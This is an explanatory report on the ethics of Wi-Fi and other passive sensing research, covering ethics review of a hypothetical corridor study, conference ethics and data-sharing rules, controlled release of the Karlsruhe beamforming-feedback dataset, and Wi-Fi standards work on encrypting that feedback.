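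Bernstein says in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about red tape. The responses are encouraging, but people who want more grants from a programme have a reason to accept its conditions. A change in design also doesn't prove that misuse became less likely. The best evidence would come from having people compare reviewed and unreviewed proposals without knowing which were which.

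The US government's dual-use research policy would not apply to a sensing study because it covers only the life sciences. The 2024 version concerns research with biological agents and toxins. An executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it, but that order also concerned biological research.

Researchers outside such programmes may have little support. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support for preventing misuse, and 14% had no such support. Although 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse.

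The survey is small and may not be representative. Of the 256 people who started it in spring 2022, 48 finished, almost all in Europe or North America. It didn't cover sensing, so it can't show how many Wi-Fi or acoustics researchers have someone to ask. The Stanford figures don't show this either, because they come from AI grant applicants at one university.

### Four weeks in a university corridor

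In a hypothetical study, a team wants to build a Wi-Fi system that raises an alarm when somebody collapses in a university corridor. The team plans to record there for four weeks. Thirty volunteers will walk through and act out falls onto mats, and about 2,000 other people will pass by.

If each passer-by walks through twice a day on 20 working days, the team will record 80,000 of their walks. If each volunteer does 40 walks, the volunteers will contribute 1,200. More than 98% of the recorded walks would then come from people who had not agreed to take part.

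The volunteers are clearly research subjects, and acting out falls creates a risk of injury that the board must consider. An American board could place the passers-by outside the rule if it judged their data non-identifiable, or it could treat them as subjects and waive the requirement for their consent. The second approach is safer for the passers-by because the board has to justify the waiver. In Europe, the team should assume that it is handling personal data unless it can show otherwise.

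Not collecting names is not enough to show that the people recorded can't be identified. For example, a lecturer might walk past a sensor at the same times every week on the way to an office with a nameplate on the door. Someone who could link the recordings of those walks would soon identify the lecturer, and might then learn when the lecturer was absent or had started to limp.

The committee should start by asking why the team needs to record passers-by. The team could train the system on volunteers alone by booking the corridor for an hour at a time. It does need ordinary foot traffic to measure false alarms, but the system could process each signal immediately and store only the time of each alarm. The team would then struggle to find out what had caused a false alarm. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a few seconds of signal around each alarm for a week and delete everything else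 immediately.

| What to ask | Possible conditions | Sign of a poor review |
|---|---|---|
| Why record passers-by? | Booked sessions for training, and only alarms kept from ordinary traffic | The committee discusses only the 30 volunteers |
| Could anybody recognise them, now or later? | Remove device addresses before storage, attach no identities, forbid re-identification and set a deletion date | The committee accepts the word "anonymous" without an explanation |
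| Can people find out and avoid it? | Signs before every entrance, fixed hours and an equally accessible route | One poster inside the corridor counts as consent |
| Are the volunteers free to refuse? | Recruitment by someone who does not teach or grade them, and a separate choice about sharing | One signature covers taking part, sharing and all future uses |
| Who may have the recordings? | No open posting and no access for campus security or managers | The form promises confidentiality but names no recipients |
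| What if the plan changes? | New approval before adding identification or sound, and a report at the end | Nobody checks the study after approving it |

Anyone who wants to avoid being recorded must be able to use the alternative route. If the corridor being recorded leads to the only lift, a wheelchair user can't avoid it, so the team should stop recording for part of the day or choose another corridor.

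Passers-by also need a way to withdraw. Someone who objects can report when they passed, and the team can delete everything recorded in those few minutes. The team can't search for just that person's walks without trying to identify them, which would undermine the privacy that withdrawal is meant to protect. This approach requires a contact address on the signs and a short delay before the team uses the data.

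Ethics committees could disagree about how much signs should reveal about the recording. People who know they are being recorded may walk differently or stay away, so researchers might prefer a vague notice about "network research". A vague notice would be hard to justify in a study of a fall detector, because a plain description of the sensing is unlikely to spoil the results. It would also hide the fact that people are being recorded, which is what they are most likely to object to.

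The end-of-study report matters because many minimal-risk studies don't need annual review under the Common Rule. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that approval before a study has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and propose a second review afterwards. In the corridor, that review could check whether the team deleted the recordings on time and how it handled objections. The ethics statements that many conferences require can't replace this review, because authors write them themselves, possibly long after the recording.

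### The case against wider review

Another layer of review takes time, which students on short projects and researchers on temporary contracts may not have. Magnus, who co-founded Stanford's review, considers expansion its biggest challenge, because handling 35 or 40 proposals is very different from handling many more. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute behind the AI grants, also reported administrative difficulties in setting up the process.

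A short initial check would avoid much of the delay. A fall detector tested only on volunteers, with no plan to share their data, could go ahead without review by a misuse panel. Studies that identify people, recover speech or record people without their knowledge would get a fuller review. The check should sort studies by what the system infers and whom it records, since a title such as "smart building analytics" could describe very different systems.

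Reviewers may also lack the expertise to judge the technology. Kohno and colleagues describe a study in which security researchers submitted flawed code to open-source projects to see whether the maintainers would catch it. Neither the researchers nor their ethics board recognised this as research on people. Both the research and open-source communities judged the study unethical, and the researchers withdrew the paper. An ethics board could easily make the same mistake about a study that uses a router's radio signals to sense people walking past.

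An ethics board has good reason to bring in somebody who understands the field. American boards are already allowed to invite outside experts, though these experts can't vote. An engineer could explain what a recording reveals, but wouldn't know from engineering alone how a landlord or an abusive partner might use it. A panel reviewing possible misuse would need people who work with tenants or with victims of abuse.

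*Bystanders and ethical review of research* (2020) opposes extending prior review to bystanders. It argues that research on human subjects needs review because good scientific design can conflict with humane treatment, and that conflict has led to serious abuses. It also argues that bystanders don't face the same conflict, and that there is no natural limit to how many people might count as bystanders.

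The first argument is weak for passive sensing, because researchers often want people to behave naturally and so have a scientific reason not to tell passers-by about the recording. The second is stronger if "bystanders" includes anyone the technology might eventually affect. But a committee can limit its review to people within range of the sensor during the study, and leave wider effects to a misuse panel.

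The hardest objection to answer is that ethics review can limit academic freedom. Reviewers who dislike a topic can call it dangerous, and nobody can reliably predict how others will use a result. Kaffee and colleagues cite Marchant and Pope's warning that research bans are hard to enforce internationally and that people could misuse them for parochial ends. If a university refuses a study, a company or a foreign laboratory may also do it anyway, with less care for the people it records.

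Reviewers can respect that freedom by attaching conditions to the data and the recording while leaving the research question alone. They would then refuse a study only in the rare cases where no condition made the likely harm acceptable, and they would give written reasons and a right of appeal. Under this approach, a panel could have approved the Karlsruhe study, which set out to recognise people through Wi-Fi, and required controlled access to the recordings, as the researchers themselves chose to do. If the panel had judged the study by its topic, it might have refused it, and the public would have learned less about the danger of unencrypted feedback.

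## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

When a panel approves an identification study on condition of controlled access, the authors still have to decide how much of the method to print, whether to post their code and who may have the recordings. Conferences, where much of this research appears, then decide whether to accept those choices.

### What the conferences ask for

The four leading academic conferences in computer security can all reject a paper over ethics, but they differ on whether authors must write anything about ethics.

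The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks the most of authors for 2027. All authors must fill in an ethics field when they register a paper, even if only to write "None", and must include the text in the published version. Authors who develop a new tool should also discuss in detail whether and how somebody could use it for harm. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 requires an ethics appendix only for work that raises potential concerns, such as research on people or user data. CCS rejects papers without review if they lack a required appendix. It also warns that an ethics committee's approval isn't always enough to show that a study was ethical.

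The NDSS Symposium expects authors to anticipate harm from publishing their research as well as from doing it, and it can reject a paper that fails to address such harm, whatever its scientific merit. The ethics section is optional for 2027, but an author with a new way to recognise people would therefore be unwise to skip it.

USENIX Security has relaxed its ethics rules. The conference first made an ethics section mandatory in 2025, which surprised many authors. More than 20% of papers in the first cycle were rejected, mainly because the section was missing, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues of ethics rules at the four conferences. For 2026, every paper had to include an ethics appendix, and authors had to attest that their plans for after publication were ethical too. For 2027 the appendix is only "strongly encouraged", although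 reviewers must still assess the ethics of every paper and its implications.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects any 2026 paper submitted without its checklist, but answering "No" is generally not a reason for rejection if the authors justify it. Reviewers can send a paper to separate ethics reviewers, who suggest ways to reduce harm and leave the decision to the programme committee. NeurIPS (2026) describes rejection on ethical grounds as rare and reserved for gross violations. In past cases, the conference gave authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

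Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should consult local law before collecting or analysing bulk surveillance data, and nobody should use surveillance to predict protected characteristics such as race or sexuality. The code also "strongly" discourages work that could be used to deny people their right to privacy. A literal reading would discourage almost all passive sensing, including fall alarms, so reviewers have to judge for themselves how likely and how serious the misuse would be. The conference can revoke a paper's publication status if it later discovers a violation.

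Wireless and mobile conferences publish much of the research that improves sensing, and the best known, ACM MobiCom, asks authors the least about ethics. Its *Call for papers* for 2027 invites work on sensing, localization and tracking, and lists originality, technical soundness, significance, rigour and impact as its review criteria, but does not ask for an ethics statement. Authors must follow the human-participants policy of ACM, the computing society that publishes the proceedings, and ACM can retract a paper that breaks it. The policy also applies to authors at SenSys and UbiComp, two other important venues for sensing research that publish through ACM.

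MobiSys, a sister conference of MobiCom, goes a little further. ACM SIGMOBILE's *Call For Papers* asks authors to certify that their work went through an ethics review if they experimented on people or analysed non-public data about them, even if the data was anonymised. This doesn't cover authors who only reuse a public dataset, so someone could build an identification system from public recordings that volunteers made for another purpose without having to certify an ethics review.

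| Conference | Who must write about ethics? | Who considers it? | Can it lead to rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Everyone, though "None" is a valid answer | Reviewers, and an ethics committee for papers they flag | Yes, the chairs decide |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Authors whose work raises potential concerns | Reviewers and track chairs | Yes, and without review if a required appendix is missing |
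| NDSS Symposium 2027 | Nobody | Reviewers, and an ethics board for papers they flag | Yes, whatever the scientific merit |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Nobody, though the call strongly encourages it | Reviewers, for every paper | Yes, the chairs and committee decide |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Everyone, through the checklist | Reviewers, and ethics reviewers for papers they flag | Rarely, but a missing checklist means rejection |
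| ACM MobiCom 2027 | Nobody | The call names no one | Not under the listed criteria, but ACM can retract a paper |

A team with a better way to recognise people by their walk could submit it to either a security conference or a mobile computing one. IEEE would ask how somebody could misuse it, while MobiCom's criteria concern how well it works. Even if the team chose MobiCom for other reasons, it would not have to answer the question about misuse. MobiCom's chairs could easily fix this by adopting the IEEE field on misuse.

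Even where an ethics committee exists, it has limited power and a narrow membership. According to Hantke and colleagues, one or two members usually examine a flagged paper, ask the authors questions and make a recommendation, but the programme chairs decide. IEEE and NDSS draw members from their own programme committees, so a paper on sensing people through walls may never reach anyone outside computer security.

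Rejection also does little to keep a method secret. IEEE and USENIX let authors post a paper publicly during review, and NDSS discourages but does not forbid it. A programme chair who rejects an identification paper should expect people to read it anyway. The chair has more influence over what accompanies the paper, such as the code and recordings.

### How often authors discuss ethics

Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four security conferences for terms associated with ethics. In 2024, 22.3% of accepted papers contained at least one. USENIX Security had the highest share at 28.3%, and CCS the lowest at 16.5%. These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s.

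A paper needed only a single mention to be counted, so the share with a useful discussion must be smaller. But some security papers concern mathematics or software and may have little to discuss. The researchers warn that growth in fields that study people could explain part of the rise. Their count stops before USENIX made the section mandatory, so it can't show whether the mandate improved the discussion.

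The researchers also interviewed 20 people in the field. Several warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, including ethics sections written by language models. The interviews covered every planned research area except wireless security, the one closest to Wi-Fi sensing.

Research on people's movements has a similar record. Tonetto, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research*, reviewed 118 papers that used 149 datasets, mostly from phones, online services and transport cards. Every paper stated that user identifiers were anonymised, but some said nothing else about privacy. The review also cites a study of 117 internet-measurement papers, almost two-thirds of which had no ethics section. Neither review focused on passive sensing, but both suggest that researchers often leave out privacy or ethics unless they are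 required to address them.

### Rules that push towards release

Security conferences now press authors to share their data and code. USENIX requires every 2027 paper to include an "Open Science" appendix that describes the artifacts, meaning the code, data and models behind the results, or explains why the authors can't provide them. Authors who can make their artifacts public must do so for their paper to be accepted. For 2026, USENIX said it would reject already accepted papers if their authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason, and that authors who couldn't share a dataset should normally still share the code.

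USENIX and CCS both allow good exceptions to sharing artifacts. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" and harm to study subjects, and CCS accepts the privacy of participants and the danger of releasing an attack too early. But USENIX authors must justify withholding a set of recordings, while they can release one without any written justification. Releasing recordings of people's bodies is harder to reverse than withholding them. A programme chair could address this by asking authors what the people recorded had agreed to and what a stranger could learn from the files.

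Both conferences want authors to provide artifacts for confidential review, which is sensible because reviewers can check a result without the data becoming public. But authors must use links that do not track visitors, so that reviewers stay anonymous. A team that put biometric recordings behind such a link could not tell who had downloaded them. CCS encourages authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts, which is the better choice here. Alternatively, the chairs could hold the recordings and let named reviewers examine them.

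### What each part of a release gives away

"Publish or withhold" is too crude a choice, because a sensing project produces several things that people can use in different ways.

| Part | What a defender gains | What another researcher gains | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | A reason to change a product or a law | A claim to test | Knowledge that an attempt might work |
| The method | An understanding of what a fix must prevent | Enough to rebuild the system, with effort | The same, given expertise and data |
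| The code | A quick way to test a fix | A fair comparison and a chance to find errors | Less work and less need for expertise |
| The trained model | A ready-made test | A check on the published figures | A working tool, if it works in other places |
| The recordings | Realistic material for testing a fix | A way to compare methods on the same people | Material for a better system, and for learning more about the participants |

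Of the things researchers can publish, the finding itself usually offers the most benefit relative to its danger. If a paper shows that unencrypted Wi-Fi feedback can be used to identify people, a router maker can act on that, while a burglar can do very little with it. Publishing code and models makes more difference to people without technical skills. A state security service could probably rebuild a published method, but a landlord or an abusive partner would need software that runs after a few clicks.

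The danger of a trained model depends largely on how well it works in other places. The Karlsruhe model can recognise only the volunteers it was trained on and mostly fails when the receiver moves, so publishing it would give a stalker almost nothing. A model that recognised new people in new buildings would be far more dangerous, but it would also be far more useful to researchers, so there would be more pressure to release it.

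Withholding too much can make published results harder to check, as happened with WiKI-Eve, the attack on typed PINs. Its developers released neither the model nor the data, so Kortz and colleagues had to rebuild the attack before they could test it on other phones. Until then, anyone assessing the danger had only the original, much more alarming figures. If the developers had let other researchers test their model, a correction might have come sooner and taken much less work. But open code doesn't guarantee honest claims, since the RuView project advertised 100% accuracy while anyone could read its code.

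### How the Karlsruhe team released its work

The three researchers published the paper under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. The paper describes the method and reports its accuracy, so specialists could try to repeat the work with their own volunteers. The researchers treated the recordings differently.

Todt and colleagues acknowledge that posting everything would better fit the principles of open science, but call restricted sharing an "advisable compromise" given how much the data could reveal. Of the 197 participants, 181 had agreed to restricted sharing.

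Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2026), in *Dataset to BFId*, released a 64.1-gigabyte archive with encrypted contents. To open it, researchers apply through Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *BFId Dataset* page by filling in a form and uploading a signed agreement. The archive's catalogue entry is still labelled "Open Access", which could mislead an American ethics board because US rules make it much easier to reuse publicly available recordings. The board should check for the encryption and the agreement before accepting the label.

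The signed contract, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *BFId Dataset Release Agreement*, allows only academic research and forbids commercial use. Every user must sign it, and students and postdoctoral researchers without permanent contracts also need a permanent member of staff to sign. Users may not pass the data on, even to another department of their own university. They must cite the paper in anything they publish about the data, and should send the team a copy.

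The request page describes a dataset of 197 people, but 16 of them did not consent to sharing their data. Neither the page nor the catalogue entry states whether the archive excludes those 16. The team may well have removed them, and one added sentence would make this clear.

### What a signature can and cannot enforce

The agreement should stop casual misuse. An applicant has to give a name and an institution, and a professor who co-signs for a student has a reason to ask what the student plans to do. If someone posts the recordings online, the university has a written promise to rely on. It can refuse that person further access, complain to their employer or go to court.

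The university will have trouble finding out about less visible breaches. A researcher could lend the files to a colleague or use them in a company project without anyone in Karlsruhe noticing. The agreement gives the university no right to check and does not require users to report a leak. Once somebody has decrypted a copy, the university has no technical means of getting it back. The agreement also binds only those who sign it, so it offers little protection against a thief or a foreign intelligence service.

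The agreement lacks several useful commitments from users, who do not promise to leave participants unidentified, store the files securely or delete them when their project ends. Participants could withdraw from the study at any time, but the agreement has no procedure for removing their recordings from copies already distributed. European users still have duties under data protection law, and many universities have their own security rules, but users elsewhere may be bound by neither.

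The agreement includes an indemnity that requires researchers to cover the university's losses if their use of the data leads to a claim. This protects the university but does not directly help participants if someone recognises them.

Other clauses are too strict to take literally. The agreement forbids modifying the dataset or copying any part of it, but a researcher can hardly analyse 64 gigabytes of recordings without doing both. The university presumably means that nobody may circulate an altered version. Because even honest users have to read the clause loosely, it is hard to enforce against someone who misuses the data. The agreement also doesn't mention trained models. A user who trained a model on the recordings and posted it online could argue that this did not distribute the dataset, although the model might be able to recognise the people recorded.

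The ban on commercial use also excludes some of the people best placed to help. Under the standard agreement, a chip maker could not use the recordings to test whether a software update stopped identification. The university couldn't simply waive the rule, because participants had agreed to have their recordings shared with scientists for research, and a company's product test may not count. Digital-rights groups and journalists face the same barrier when they want to check an alarming claim. Teams planning similar studies could offer participants the option of letting manufacturers use the recordings only to test protections.

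A university that wants more control can keep the recordings on its own computers. Outside researchers send in their programs, and the university runs them and returns only the results. Because nobody outside receives a copy, if a participant withdraws, the university can remove their recordings from every later analysis. Someone has to check the programs and results, though, and a small research group may not have the staff. For most groups, a better agreement with a deletion date would be a realistic first step.

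### Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Security researchers have long argued that weaknesses should be published because makers fix them faster when the public knows. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that publication can also cause harm by giving malicious people tools and methods. The same paper can have both effects, so the decision to publish should depend on which is larger.

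Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) analyzes whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can understand and apply it. The same questions apply to defenders, who also need to find a solution. That depends on how much effort they can devote to it, whether an effective solution exists and how easily it can spread to everyone who needs it.

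Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers, because a company that learns of the flaw can often write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue against assuming the same of AI research, because many harmful uses of AI have no equivalent of a patch.

Passive sensing contains examples of both. Engineers designed the system that sends beamforming feedback unencrypted, and they could change it in a later version. Publishing the Karlsruhe finding therefore gave standards bodies and manufacturers information they could act on, although a fix would reach homes slowly because people keep old routers for years. The researchers could also tell the standards bodies before telling the public.

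Radio reflections from a body are hard to mask. Todt and colleagues reviewed defences that add random noise to Wi-Fi signals and found none promising for real use. Existing versions were prototypes on specialist radio equipment, and the noise would probably slow the network. Footsteps and voices are even harder to protect, since a software update can't change how a person walks. If a paper makes footstep recognition more accurate, the people being sensed may have no defence except to avoid the building.

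A paper about a signal that nobody can patch can still help with defence, because people can respond without a technical fix. A lawmaker can restrict identification by footsteps, and a hospital can refuse to buy a system that stores raw vibrations. They need to know that the method works and under what conditions, but they don't need the code. For these signals, the balance therefore favours publishing the finding and being more careful with the tools.

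What attackers gain from publication also differs from case to case. Researchers had identified people from Wi-Fi channel state information for years before the Karlsruhe study, so a capable state already had good reason to look at Wi-Fi. Todt and colleagues deliberately used a simple model to show that an attacker would not need specialist knowledge of radio. This made their warning more convincing, but potential attackers could learn the same thing from it.

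Researchers often justify publication by saying it "raises awareness". Reviewers should ask who would become aware and what those people could then do. In the case of the Karlsruhe study, router makers could encrypt the feedback. If researchers can't say who could defend against the technique in their paper, or how, they may still have a good scientific reason to publish, but they shouldn't present the paper as a contribution to defence.

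### What happened to computer-vision research

The best evidence that conference papers can have much effect on surveillance comes from research on cameras. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2025) traced papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, to the patents that cited them. Their collection included more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2021 and more than 23,000 patents.

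The researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. In the larger collection, five times as many papers were linked to patents that enable surveillance in the 2010s as in the 1990s. They also found that authors often avoided mentioning people directly, for instance by including them among the "objects" a system detects.

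The study provides good evidence that surveillance technology draws on mainstream research as well as on a few unscrupulous laboratories. It doesn't show how much surveillance resulted. Companies patent many things they never build, and a patent can cite a paper as background without depending on it. Part of the fivefold increase must reflect the growth of the field. The study also defines "surveillance" broadly, to cover many ways of extracting data about people, so its figures don't separate welcome uses from oppressive ones.

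The percentages can't be applied to camera-free sensing. By definition, every passive-sensing paper extracts information about people, so a similar count would be near 100% and uninformative. A more useful study would sort the citing patents by what they infer and about whom. It would count a patent for a fall alarm in the user's own bedroom separately from one for recognising passers-by.

Research may also reach products by other routes. The vendor Origin already had its Wi-Fi sensing in homes when its employees wrote about it, and the US government paid directly for one of the through-wall radars. Restraint by university researchers would not have stopped either. The lesson about wording still applies here, however. Radar engineers routinely call the people they detect "targets", and a paper on "device-free localization" may be about tracking people without their knowledge. Reviewers can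 ask authors to state in the abstract that their system senses people, and whether those people have to agree to it.

### Choosing between openness and restraint

Openness has benefits beyond defence. Other researchers can find mistakes, laboratories without money for a 197-person study can still contribute, and the public can learn what companies and governments may be able to do. Secrecy could leave the knowledge with those who have the most resources and the least reason to explain themselves. If one team holds back, it may also achieve little if another publishes a month later.

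The main reason for restraint is that researchers can open controlled-access files later but can't take back files they have already posted. Participants bear much of the risk from recordings, and a promise of better science does not entitle researchers to go beyond what participants agreed to. Delaying release can also help if somebody uses the time to prepare a fix.

These arguments mostly concern different parts of a release, so they conflict less than they seem to. Most of the public benefit comes from publishing the finding and a candid account of its limits, while most of the avoidable danger comes from releasing recordings and ready-made tools. The arguments do conflict over code for identifying people. Those who worry most about exaggerated claims will want the code open so that anyone can test it, while those who worry most about stalkers will want applicants vetted. Vetted access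 serves both groups reasonably well if researchers answer requests quickly, which WiKI-Eve's developers did not.

Researchers who develop a new defence face a similar problem, because they must test it against a strong attack and may have to build one. They should publish the defence in full, because a protection that outsiders can't examine may give people false confidence. They can release the attack separately, on stricter terms.

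A team should consider what each recipient of its recordings needs. Someone studying falls can use recordings without participant numbers, but someone studying identification has to know which walks belong to the same person. If the team offered two versions, fewer people would receive the more sensitive one. The version without numbers would still not be anonymous, because a recipient might be able to match the walks, so it needs an agreement too.

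| Decision | A new defence | A new way to identify people | A large set of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Publish, including the attacks that still succeed | Publish, with the number of people, the conditions and the failures | Publish a description of who took part and what they agreed to |
| Method | Publish in full | Publish enough for specialists to check it, without advice on covert use | Publish how the team recruited and recorded people |
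| Code | Open for the defence, on request for the attack | For reviewers and vetted applicants at first, then open if a fix is in place or the code adds little to what is public | Open, if it only reads the files |
| Trained model | Open, unless it can recognise people | Vetted access, and none if it works on strangers in new places and nobody can stop it | State in the agreement who may share models trained on the data |
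| Recordings | Synthetic data, or vetted access | Vetted access, and only for participants who agreed | Vetted access with a deletion date, or analysis on the holder's own computers |
| Whom to tell first | Makers who could adopt it | Makers and standards bodies, if they could fix the weakness | Participants, before any use they did not agree to |
| Reason to be stricter | Testing the defence required a stronger attack than any already public | The paper mainly improves accuracy, and no defender can use the improvement | The files include speech, children, homes or people who never agreed |
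| Reason to be more open | Makers need the attack code to test their products | Other researchers doubt the result and can't check it | Participants gave informed consent to open release, and the files reveal little about them |

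## Getting weaknesses fixed in wireless standards and products

Researchers who find a weakness in software usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix it before telling the public. They write to the maker privately and agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The maker releases a patch in the meantime, so most users can be safe before the details appear.

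Wireless sensing is hard to prevent by fixing products, because a body changes a radio wave even if the router has no faults, so there may be no bug to remove. Where a fix is possible, no single company can make it alone. A phone maker can't start encrypting a message that another company's router has to read unencrypted, so the industry has to agree on a new format and people then have to buy devices that use it. Todt, who co-led the Karlsruhe study, said in *Is your WiFi spying on you?* (Dumé, 2025) that even a better standard would have limited effect because millions of vulnerable devices are already in use.

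Secrecy is also hard to keep. The 802.11 working group of IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, has hundreds of members, many from competing companies, and posts working documents online. For other signals, there may be nobody to report a weakness to. No standards body covers footsteps, and the companies best placed to act on keyboard eavesdropping are probably those whose software controls access to the microphone.

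Researchers can privately warn router and chip makers about weaknesses in anything a software update could change, and send the standards group a public proposal. Before sending a proposal, they should find out which group is responsible and whether its text is still open to changes.

### A warning that came after the standard

Wi-Fi devices have sent beamforming feedback (BFI) unencrypted since Wi-Fi 5, whose standard dates from 2013. In February 2025, Xiao and colleagues presented their method for using this feedback to detect from outside whether anyone is in a building. In tests with eight routers, it was right 82.7% of the time when somebody was there and 96.7% when nobody was. In October, Todt and colleagues presented their study on identifying people from the same feedback. They urged that the Wi-Fi sensing standard, IEEE 802.11bf, either add effective privacy protection or abandon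 beamforming entirely.

By then the standard was finished. According to IEEE (2025), the standard document, it was approved on 28 May 2025 and published on 26 September 2025. IEEE 802.11's *Wireless Local Area Networks* page confirms the publication date. The Karlsruhe paper, which appeared at a conference that opened on 13 October, still called the standard "planned". In late November Dumé called it "forthcoming", so readers may well have thought there was still time to change it.

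The weakness also matters to companies that sell security products. Some systems recognise a device or person by the characteristics of the radio channel, or derive a secret key from them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, defeated such systems by reconstructing the channel from the feedback. They succeeded within five attempts in 73% of cases when the device had several antennas, and at the first attempt in over 93% when it had one. Manufacturers that are not concerned about the privacy of passers-by may care more about a security product that accepts the wrong person.

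### What the sensing standard protects

Todt and colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote that IEEE planned to standardise sensing "without any privacy protections". *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) already lists security and privacy among the candidate features. The same year, IEEE 802.11 (2022) recorded a decision to define public and protected versions of the main sensing messages. The published standard accordingly contains a protected version of the report that one device uses to send its measurements to another.

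These protected messages prevent outsiders from getting sensing data. They can't help a visitor who objects to being sensed by the router's owner, because the devices exchange the messages with each other and only measure the visitor's body. Changing the message format is unlikely to settle whether the visitor has consented.

The standard also supports sensing sessions with devices that have not joined the network, and "sensing by proxy", in which a device has a router arrange measurements and pass on the results. Router makers will have to decide which devices may request sensing, and they should tell the owner when one does.

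An outsider with suitable equipment may also be able to measure the radio signals directly, without the reports. Participants in the 802.11bf group discussed protection against this in 2022. According to IEEE 802.11's *Offline sensing security requirements session*, a message to the group's mailing list, they agreed that it made no sense to adopt security mechanisms for the radio signal until they understood the threats. That was reasonable, but the two papers that would have helped most came out three years later.

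### What the privacy amendment adds

Another group, which works on the separate privacy amendment IEEE 802.11bi, already had the feedback on its agenda. The amendment mainly addresses the tracking and profiling of users, for example by following a phone through the address it transmits. IEEE 802.11's *IEEE P802.11-Task Group bi (EPP) Meeting Update* explains that complying with the existing standard does not sufficiently protect people from this.

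*TGbi Requirements Tracking* (Ansley, 2022) lists a requirement for an optional protected version of the beamforming reports, covering the formats used up to Wi-Fi 7. The requirement was proposed in April 2022 and the group approved it that July, long before either of the 2025 papers. When Todt and colleagues wrote that encrypting the feedback would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard, a draft of that change already existed. In March 2025, *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* (Huang, 2025) listed encryption of the reports among the features the amendment introduces.

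Progress was slow even without opposition to the idea. The first full draft went to a vote in January 2025 and drew 1,072 comments, although 89% of voters approved it. IEEE published the amendment on 23 October 2026, four and a half years after the proposal. A researcher who had given the industry the usual 90 days before disclosure would have published more than four years before the standard included a fix.

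The group also rejected a proposal to let a device use separate addresses for sensing and for ordinary data, which would have made the two harder to link. In a straw poll, 13 people supported it and 5 opposed it (72% in favour), but the formal motion failed the next day under a rule that requires 75%. The group withdrew another proposal, which aimed to stop eavesdroppers from using the measurement signals for their own sensing. Encrypting the reports therefore blocks an outsider's easiest route, but outsiders can still measure the signals directly. Encryption is still a large gain because direct measurement needs rarer hardware and works less well through walls.

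Whether households get this protection depends on manufacturers. IEEE describes the use of its standards as "wholly voluntary", and encrypting the report is optional even within the standard that includes it. Both the router and the phone must support it. Encryption is harder to build for cases where a device has very little time to prepare its report. In their submission *TX Capablities of Robust Beamforming*, Apple engineers Kneckt and Sun (2025) proposed letting devices declare support for the easier type of encrypted report separately from the harder one. A product could then truthfully advertise encrypted feedback and still send some reports unencrypted.

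A buyer should ask which reports a product encrypts and whether it does so by default. The working documents from 2025 are good evidence of what the amendment contains, but anyone writing a contract or law based on it should check the final text. IEEE makes its Wi-Fi standards free six months after publication, which for 802.11bi means late April 2027.

The next generation of Wi-Fi may make encryption harder to keep. In *Motions*, a mailing-list exchange from the IEEE 802.11 group working on 802.11bn, a member defends a proposal to help a router overhear feedback from devices on a neighbouring network so that the two routers can coordinate their beams. Asked about security, the member replies that it is beyond the scope of the motion. The routers could coordinate and still use encryption if they shared keys, but somebody has to design a way to share them, and the time to raise this is before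 the text is final.

### Comparing the technical defences

Sending feedback less often seems to offer little protection, though it looks like the simplest remedy because the router decides when to ask for it. Todt and colleagues tested this on their recordings, in which a normal walk produced about 40 feedback reports. When they removed reports evenly from each walk and retrained the model on the rest, accuracy fell only slightly. Retraining makes the test more realistic, because a real attacker would adapt too. The result also weakens the objection that the study used unusually heavy traffic to obtain frequent reports.

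Adding noise can make the feedback wrong, so the router aims its beam badly and data gets lost. Encryption mostly avoids this problem. Todt and colleagues also warn that noise added to the underlying radio signal might not survive the compression that produces the feedback report, so a defence against CSI sensing may not work against BFI sensing.

Xiao and colleagues propose scrambling the feedback that devices send to the router. The router applies a random, changing transformation to the signal it asks a device to measure. The device reports what it received, as usual, and only the router can recover the true channel from that report. Phones and laptops need no change, so a new router could protect old devices. But the router needs a small hardware change, so the defence would not work on routers people already own.

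Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback*, criticise most earlier defences as heuristic, meaning that they may confuse today's attacks without any proof about tomorrow's. Their proposal, first posted in December 2025, offers a formal guarantee based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released value can reveal. A Wi-Fi report consists of angles, each rounded to one of a fixed set of values. Ordinary rounding always gives the same answer for the same angle. The new method chooses between the two nearest values at random, with probabilities set to satisfy the limit. For any two true angles *a* and *b* that the guarantee covers, and any reported value *r*,

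P(*r* given *a*) ≤ e^ε × P(*r* given *b*).

The smaller ε is, the less an eavesdropper can learn. With ε = 0.1, any reported value is at most about 1.11 times as likely under one angle as under the other.

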